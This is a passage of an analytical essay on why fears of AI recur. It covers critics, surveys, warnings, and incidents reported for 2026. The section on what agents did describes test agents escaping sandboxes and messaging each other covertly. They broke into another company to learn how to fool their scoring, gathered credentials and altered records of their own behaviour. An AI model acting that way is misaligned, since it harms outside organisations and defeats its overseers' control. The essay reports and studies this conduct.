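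Musk also acted on his fear. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) noted in his defence that he had co-founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit company, in December 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Nishimura had built his artificial man for a similar reason. But OpenAI went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, so fear of AI probably helped speed up its development. A month after OpenAI's founding, a Washington think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and luminaries who had raised the alarm about AI, a label that suited Musk poorly because he had just helped start an AI laboratory.

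### Floridi's dark room

Floridi, then also at Oxford, became one of the most persistent critics of the alarm. His 2016 Aeon essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, compared the future of AI to a dark room, where people can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture. He dated the fear of ultraintelligent machines to Good. In his 2022 article he added that fear of a golem or a Frankenstein was "as old as human memory". The golem legends don't support that, because storytellers made the golem dangerous only in the seventeenth century.

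Floridi argued in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015) that true AI was logically possible but "utterly implausible", because nobody had any idea how to begin building it. This argument does not depend on how old the fear is. He agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that they would be in deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Rapid progress did not impress him, because growth often levels off. He borrowed a joke from The Economist, which had calculated that farm turkeys, at their recent rate of growth, would be as big as people in 150 years.

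Floridi thus conceded the part of Hawking's warning that sounds most like a horror story, and disputed only whether anyone could build such a machine. He was right that we shouldn't expect something merely because it is possible. But not knowing how to do something is also weak evidence that nobody will manage it. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell gave the example of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who in September 1933 dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

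Unlike many critics, Floridi made testable claims. He offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the Loebner Prize gold medal by July 2018. The contest is based on Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human. No program won the medal by that date. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, Floridi (2016) wrote that there had been no progress towards passing the test. He described a judge who told a program that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, then asked what was too small. The program replied that it was not a walking encyclopaedia. The Next Web objected that the same program had scored 107 out of 120 points overall for its answers.

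Within a few years, language models answered most questions of this kind correctly. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges in short text conversations took one model for the human more often than not. Floridi had also written that his robot vacuum cleaner would never use his credit card to book itself a holiday. Software assistants can now book holidays for their owners, but they don't want holidays themselves. His remark has therefore held up better than his conclusion that existing smart technologies were no step towards full AI.

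Floridi thought machines were succeeding without any intelligence. He wrote that a phone could beat a chess master, though such devices were no cleverer than a toaster. But Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine be very good at reaching its goal, so a lack of understanding offers little protection, even if Floridi is right that machines understand nothing.

Floridi also called the worry an irresponsible distraction for rich countries, and in 2022 he pointed out that 2.2 billion people lacked safe drinking water. Simeone connects this complaint with what the scholar Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm that builds up out of sight and gets less attention than a sudden catastrophe. Spectacular dangers do tend to draw attention away from less dramatic ones, but Floridi did not show that anyone had neglected water supplies because of worry about superintelligence.

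### Lanier's unpaid translators

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) argued that people who welcomed superior machines and people who dreaded them were telling the same story, a version of the Frankenstein myth that he compared to a religion. He wanted people to notice the human work behind the machines. Translation programs of the time matched phrases in a new document with examples from millions of human translators. The programs needed fresh examples every day, and nobody paid the translators for them. The more a program looked like an independent mind, the easier it was to forget those people. Lanier's criticism remains relevant, as writers and artists have since sued AI companies for using their work without permission. However, it concerns fairness, and a machine built from unpaid labour could still be dangerous.

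Lanier addressed the danger with a thought experiment in which someone invents a cheap killer drone that anyone can print at home. Terrorists, disaffected teenagers or an AI program might direct a swarm of them. Lanier thought it hardly mattered which, because the drones do the killing and society has to control them in any case. Controlling the drones is sensible, but who directs them matters too, because police can arrest teenagers, while an AI controller of the kind Bostrom described could look for another weapon or persuade people to act for it. Lanier also observed that no program was good enough to run such an attack "for the time being", which was true in 2014 but could not be relied on to stay true.

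### What eighty experts said

Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking people in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The association elects fellows for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied.

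| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still very worried. They wrote that Etzioni's reasoning implied people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom himself had said that experts in his surveys gave too little weight to late arrival dates. Dafoe and Russell were too generous to Good, though, when they wrote that he had never called superintelligence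 imminent. In 1962 he had guessed that it would arrive in 1978.

They were right about the main point, since Etzioni had asked only about the date, not how great the danger was. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the danger. More than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 29 had replied, and "bad" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction. Dafoe was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which reported that the two surveys' results were similar. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell.

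Some experts doubted that superintelligence would ever arrive. A 2016 report from AI100, a long-term study of AI, stated that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), was surprised that AI researchers themselves were now saying this.

Later surveys asked about extinction, but their wording was also disputed. In one described in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the respondents gave at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that Etzioni had polled, objected that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from practically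 zero to 99 per cent, so widely spread that their average is little guide to the danger.

No machine had met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence when Etzioni's ten-year window closed in March 2026, so all eighty fellows were right about those ten years. The 25-year window runs until 2041.

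## The alarm since 2023, and what AI systems have done

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model that could pass many professional examinations. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, whose research had helped make such models possible. They asked whether people should create "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". No laboratory stopped, and Musk launched a new one that year.

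The signatories gave no date for a disaster, so the fact that none has happened does not prove them wrong. But companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and anyone who expected one of the next few models to cause a disaster was wrong, at least about the timing.

### Warnings from the builders

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI, and the heads of three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement contains no probability, date or cause, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 90 per cent could both sign it.

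Few of the people who raised earlier alarms were building what they feared. Čapek wrote plays, and Joy's company sold computers, not robots. The signatories of 2023 knew their own models better than any outsider did, so their claims about those models carry weight. But they had no experience with a superintelligence, and they had a commercial interest in AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its output scores well, rather than writing goals into it, so whatever drives the system afterwards may match the intended goal only loosely. They compare this to how people evolved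 a taste for sweet things because sugar supplies energy, then invented sweeteners that supply none. They conclude that a machine far more capable than humans, with goals equally remote from what its makers intended, would have no reason to leave people the resources they live on, and that its makers would not get a second attempt.

This fills a gap in Bostrom's argument, which established that a dangerous goal was possible but not that training would produce one. The weak point is the certainty of the title. A loose match between the machine's goals and the intended ones may still be close enough for people to live with, and most people who use sweeteners still eat. The title's prediction also depends on the machine gaining a decisive lead before anyone notices and corrects its odd preferences.

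A month later the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

By then some AI developers thought the language of the warnings had become too extreme. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that the doom talk of 2023 and 2024 was often "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He thought the later swing towards optimism was just as unfortunate, because "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Amodei agrees with much of what sceptics say about the style of the alarm but rejects their conclusion.

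Amodei himself uses a story in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. He is making Wiener's point about time, that a government may understand a danger perfectly and still act too late.

### Pacing the frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to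 slow down yet. They believed that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz printed the employees' open letter with a count of signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though many of the others may not have been asked. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

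Soares thought it far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent, and that officials would close a bridge if engineers disagreed like this about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate because it let people with different beliefs make the same request. Soares is right that even his lower range would be intolerable for a bridge. But engineers can calculate the load on a bridge, while there is no agreed method for estimating the percentages for AI, and a bridge, unlike AI, has an owner who can close it.

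Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has long wanted to accelerate AI, described the break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden". On 12 September Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two days later ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported that the industry's own warnings had revived a long-running debate.

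### Good's fourth step, with data

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) was the most careful statement of the alarm that autumn. Its 22 authors included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper addressed whether each machine's improvements to the next would grow or shrink, a question I. J. Good had left open in 1965.

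They describe the same mechanism as Good, but with a growing workforce of AI systems in place of his single machine. They estimate that once systems reach the level of expert researchers, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of such researchers. Anthropic said publicly that its systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 under only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March.

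Whether this leads to an explosion depends largely on the returns to research effort, called *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and *r* measures whether the growing workforce can more than make up for this.

| Value of *r* after full automation | What happens to AI progress |
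|---|---|
| Below 1 | It fades, as in a series of gains that keep halving |
| Exactly 1 | It continues at the same rate |
| Above 1 | It accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1 |

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

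Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of *r* come from limited data and simplified models, and that several obstacles could prevent or slow an explosion. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and if the tests must grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. They also say that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

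They mention extinction once, as the extreme case. They reason that people who do less of the research will lose the chance and the skill to spot problems, and that systems with the wrong aims might then corrupt the design of their successors or spread beyond their operators' computers. They write that this "could potentially" end in humanity's marginalisation or extinction. They give more space to the risk that a government or company would use such systems to seize power, which could happen even if the systems obeyed their operators.

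Unlike Good, these authors name the quantity their conclusion depends on, report an estimate of it, and list the data that would change that estimate. They may still be wrong, but critics can now dispute a specific number, and companies already hold much of the evidence that would settle the dispute.

### The case against the alarm

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written around 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the Center's James Lewis calls the existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". He sees AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including those about overpopulation and the famine that the New Republic announced in 1964. He also argues that exaggerating dangers leads to bad rules, which hold back growth and hurt the poor more than elites.

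Anyone who proposes limits should answer the last point, since delayed medicines and lost income are real harms. The list is less convincing. It includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which Lewis contrasts with the seven million recorded deaths from Covid-19. But the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was not far off. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war, which he thinks did threaten humanity's existence. If one technology has posed such a threat, the rest of the list cannot show that another never will. Lewis would have to examine AI itself to show that it won't, and he says almost nothing about how it works.

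In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, responded in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought some of his claims true, but considered others speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Marcus wrote that AI already does harm and carries many real risks, and that the constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, so he was hardly complacent about AI, and his view is compatible with wanting strict regulation.

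Yann LeCun goes furthest in rejecting the alarm. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported on 1 October that he was unworried and thought Amodei "deluded". Eleven days later in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, as Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that today's systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, and that they understand the physical world too poorly to control anyone. He also argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will appear overnight. He thought that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

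LeCun has a strong case about the physical world, where machines still lag badly. If progress stays gradual, institutions will also have more time to respond. But when he said that current AI reproduces old knowledge, he made an exception for mathematics and software, and Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to start in software. The comparison with jets also helps his opponents. Passengers can trust a jet because engineers tested the design, regulators certified it and investigators studied every crash for decades. People who want limits on AI are mostly asking for similar testing and oversight.

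Politicians who reject limits usually argue that if a country slows down and its rival does not, the rival gets the technology first and the danger remains. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In September 2026 CBS News quoted President Trump as saying that the United States was not "going to be putting on brakes". This argument from competition doesn't show that the danger is small. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also start from the premise that nobody will slow down alone, but conclude that governments should make it possible to slow down together. Chan and colleagues raise a further objection to that plan, against their own position, that a government with the power to slow AI could use it against every company except a favourite.

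### Two questions that surveys should keep apart

In 2016, Oren Etzioni concluded that superintelligent AI posed little danger because experts expected it to be far off. People now make the opposite mistake and treat every forecast that it will arrive soon as a forecast of catastrophe.

The largest survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in late 2023, drew 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. Thomas Dietterich criticised its wording. Taken together, the respondents gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. The two dates should be close, since occupations consist of tasks, yet they are 69 years apart.

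The answers about catastrophe have a similar flaw. The median estimate for extinction or a permanent loss of power was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent in another group whose question added a cause, people's inability to control advanced AI. The second figure should not be higher, because adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. The survey is therefore poor evidence for any particular figure, though it is good evidence that many researchers do not regard the danger as negligible.

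Practised forecasters are less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to debate for months. Some were specialists in various dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The debate hardly changed either group's estimates. The superforecasters had also given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given 8.6 per cent. AI did reach it. But when the institute checked the short-term forecasts, people who feared extinction were neither more nor less accurate than the rest, so the results don't show which group's estimate of extinction is more reliable.

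In 2026 the institute asked a different panel of experts when AI would outdo even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. That is much later than the dates Coxon and his former colleagues have in mind, and the forecast does not assess how dangerous such AI would be.

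Individual warnings grew more specific towards the end of 2026:

- Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, Inc. Russia reported. In November he added that dangerous changes might begin within 6 to 12 months.
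- A safety researcher at Anthropic gave a chance above 10 per cent that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.
- Nikola Jurkovic, another safety researcher, published a warning to his loved ones in late November. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) summed it up.

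These numbers cannot be averaged because they concern different outcomes. People might lose control of AI and survive, and "risk to humanity" could mean almost anything. Christiano calls his own figures subjective, but they imply that he expects the danger to grow. A 4 per cent risk in the first year and 15 per cent over three years means nearly 6 per cent in each of the other two. Three quiet years would hardly refute him, since he thinks they are by far the most likely outcome, but they would count much more heavily against anyone who had said 50 per cent.

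### What the agents did in 2026

Seneca advised asking first whether anything is wrong today. For created minds, the answer until recently was always no, or at worst that the program Eurisko had misbehaved.

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant each to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did several things no human had told them to do. They got around both restrictions, leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems and took credentials and some private data, then gained full control of a group of research computers on OpenAI's own network.

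OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days on the premises examining what the agents had done and why. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' written reasoning shows that they had found a way to cheat on the test within hours but worried that the scoring program would detect it. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

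The worry was mistaken. OpenAI found that its version of the scoring program did not check for this kind of cheating, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company. Nearly all the tasks they discussed came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some agents noticed that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against reaching its goal.

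The case fits Wiener's warning that a machine may pursue the goal it was given rather than the one its makers intended. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents tried to get a passing mark. This difference did not matter until they became capable enough to get the mark by other means. Nothing in their reasoning resembles the grievance of Frankenstein's creature or the ambition of Čapek's Radius.

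After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test and entered a real organisation's systems. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed signs that its target was real but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026. An unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped when it met such signs.

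### How much of the fear these cases bear out

The agents acted outside their instructions, evaded limits people had set, and worked together when they were supposed to work separately. Some tried to alter the records of their own behaviour, although Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed intent on deceiving humans. For decades these behaviours had existed only in stories and arguments, but now real systems have shown them.

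None of the incidents involved a lasting loss of control. OpenAI's staff began to shut down the tests once an alarm alerted them on 19 July, and they later locked away the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's customers lost no data, nobody died, and there is no sign that any agent wanted to harm people. To cause human extinction, AI systems would have to keep themselves running on computers their owners could not find, gain much greater powers and defeat a determined effort to stop them. Brown and Duguid's jibe about counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million" applies to anyone who treats those steps as trivial.

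The speed of the shutdown is only partly reassuring, because it began so late. Agents had first left messages for one another in May, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this that month. The people who handled a related fault in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several chances to act. Like Wiener's patient who cannot feel his legs, OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, though it had the means to stop them all along.

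The evidence is mixed for Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek resources and preserve itself. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, much as he would predict. Greenblatt describes others that, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring program reacted. Ending a run may mean little to such a system, but these agents did not put preserving themselves first.

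LeCun had a simpler explanation, blaming leaky sandboxes (the sealed-off computers in which companies test their models), as Constantin (2026) reported in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. He is right that a better seal would have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI has since built stronger ones. But a leak explains only how the agents got out, not why they spent days looking for leaks or went on after writing that they had no permission. OpenAI traced this behavior to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, and called the incident a "warning shot". Sponsors of three state AI safety laws used the same phrase in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

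The outside inquiry had limits too. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the company's safeguards were adequate. They took no payment, but they relied on the material the company gave them.

Even so, people can now test parts of the fear by experiment, which neither Wiener nor Joy could do. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models. Both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what the company called "concerning rates". If training reduces the behaviour, that is evidence against the belief that it cannot be corrected.

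Each time the newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have behaved better in a real network. But Mythos 5 had also concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation. A model that misbehaves only when it concludes that its surroundings are simulated may therefore still do real damage.

In October, after these incidents, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter calling for safeguards. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are skilled at hacking, and to keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted companies to keep the most advanced models physically disconnected from outside networks at first. Six leading companies had signed a voluntary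 White House accord on safety the month before, but nobody could enforce it. LeCun did not sign the letter, though such a body might supply the safety standards he had spoken of in Seoul the day before. The European Union's technology chief thought the EU's existing AI law was sufficient.

Engineers can test a container before they trust it to hold an AI, but they have more trouble testing the AI itself. A Google DeepMind researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", identified by Mowshowitz only as Xerxes, wrote that people can check whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

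## Why the fear recurs, and why among intellectuals

For most of the two centuries before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people who feared a created mind had none to observe. Scholars have therefore looked for the cause of the fear in the people who felt it. They have proposed many explanations, nearly all of which sound plausible, but plausible explanations are easy to invent after the event. An explanation deserves more credit if it also leads to a testable prediction, such as who should be most afraid, or when.

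### Inherited stories

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who studied AI in fiction at the University of Cambridge, think that people bring expectations from stories to real machines. In 2019 they sorted the themes of about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction into four hopes and matched each with a fear. People hope that machines will let them live for ever, but fear losing their humanity in the process. They hope for a life without work, but fear that nobody will need them. They hope for perfect artificial companions, but fear that humans will lose interest in one another. They also hope to dominate their enemies with machines, but fear that the machines will rise up. If Cave and Dihal are right, the fears recur because the hopes do. The fears are familiar from stories, but they are also reasonable, because a machine powerful enough to fulfil these hopes could also be dangerous.

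The name of the field may have encouraged the comparison. On the podcast The Good Robot, Cave explains that the term "AI", which researchers chose over other names in 1956, brings to mind thousands of years of myths about artificial beings. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, preferred "complex information processing", which would probably have sounded less frightening.

People know the stories. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator*. It also cites a survey in Britain by Cave and his colleagues, who described eight common visions of AI to respondents, four of them hopeful. Six of the eight visions caused more worry than excitement. The exceptions were the visions of an easier life and a longer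 life.

These figures don't show that films cause the worry. A proper test would compare people who have seen such films with similar people who haven't, and the second group is small and probably unusual in other ways. The older stories also weaken this explanation. Homer's golden maidens were obedient and Yudl Rosenberg's golem protected the Jews of Prague, so people inherited reassuring stories along with frightening ones. Something else must explain why the frightening ones became better known.

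### Robots in Japan and the West

If stories cause the fear, people who grow up with different stories should differ in how afraid they are. Journalists often say they do. On this account, Westerners learned from *Frankenstein* to expect artificial beings to revolt, while the Japanese had Astro Boy, the kind robot hero of a comic that began in 1952, and Shinto, a religion in which spirits can live in objects.

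Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *Cultural differences in attitudes towards robots*, tested this with the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire on how people feel about dealing with robots, robots' influence on society and robots with emotions. One item is about whether something bad might happen if robots developed into living beings. Of the Dutch, Chinese, German, Mexican, American and Japanese participants, the Americans were the least negative and the Mexicans the most. The researchers were surprised that the Japanese were not particularly positive.

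The Americans in the survey minded robots least, which counts against the idea that Hollywood films such as the *Terminator* series cause the fear. But the participants were probably not typical of their countries. When the team extended the survey to 467 people in seven countries, it recruited about half of them through online communities for Sony's robot dog, Aibo, and members of those communities presumably liked robots already.

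A different questionnaire gave the stereotype some support. In *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn found that British people felt more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people did. But tests of unconscious associations make the contrast less clear again. In one, university staff in both Japan and the United States linked weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

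There is no simple divide between a fearful West and a trusting Japan. Americans and Britons differed from the Japanese in opposite directions, though on different scales, and Makoto Nishimura, whom *R.U.R.* had alarmed, was Japanese. But all these surveys were about robots that a person might meet, and someone who happily owns a robot dog may still worry about a superintelligence.

### Human drives in a machine

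The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both, he argues, because they evolved by competing with one another, but an engineer who builds a machine to solve problems has no reason to give it that wish. Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto the idea of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Lemoine Syndrome*, makes the same argument about the fear that AI will "want" to stop people from unplugging it. His title refers to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Harnad adds that Nobel laureates are as prone to the error as anyone else.

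Psychologists have good evidence that people tend to see minds in things that have none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many thought the larger triangle was a bully.

Scholars do something similar with AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like and speculative depictions of AI prevailed. One paper predicted that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its "own mortality". The review is a better guide to academic journals than to the whole debate because, as the researchers acknowledge, blogs, books and commentaries dominate the subject. They also collected the papers in September 2024, before any break-ins by AI agents.

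Projection seems to explain only some of these fears. If it were the whole cause, people would mainly fear machines that are ambitious, resentful or afraid to die, like Radius in *R.U.R.* Projection may also explain why Turing and Vinge assumed without argument that clever machines would have purposes of their own. But Elijah of Chelm's golem and Wiener's bottle factory had no desires, and Bostrom built his argument to work for a machine with no human drives. Harnad himself says that AI merely follows its users' orders, "even when the algorithm runs amok", and compares it to Nazis who followed theirs. Those people did great harm, so his comparison gives little reassurance about obedient machines.

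A related mistake is to treat human autonomy as the machine's. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a warning from the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can do this, and the mistake is easier to make when something has gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, people chose the training, the test and the inadequate barriers, so it would be a mistake to blame those choices on a wilful machine. But nobody at OpenAI chose the attack, so human decisions don't fully explain what happened.

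### Slaves, owners and heirs

Some writers think the machine stands for someone else, most obviously the exploited worker. On this view, masters fear artificial servants because they have good reason to fear human ones. The word "robot" comes from a term for forced labour, and Canning compared a freed slave to Frankenstein's creature.

Fear of revolt clearly mattered to Canning and to many people who saw *R.U.R.*, but people can fear human servants for centuries without transferring that fear to artificial ones. If the first fear reliably led to the second, slave-owning societies should have told the most stories about rebellious machines. The Romans were afraid of their slaves. In Letter 47, Seneca quotes a proverb that a man has as many enemies as he has slaves, and objects that masters make them enemies by mistreating them. Yet the artificial servants in Greek and Roman stories almost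 always obey.

In *Why We Fear AI*, Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer suspect that people who fear a superintelligence are really afraid of capital, meaning money and equipment that must keep earning more. A company that stops pursuing profit loses its market to one that doesn't, so even its chief executive cannot choose to stop. People feel this pressure as a kind of will, but they find it almost impossible to imagine a will that belongs to nobody. When computers produce text, people cannot help imagining a mind behind the words. According to Blix and Glimmer, people then attribute the will to this imagined mind, and picture a machine that always wants more, as every company must. Blix and Glimmer read Bostrom's paperclip maker as a description of a business.

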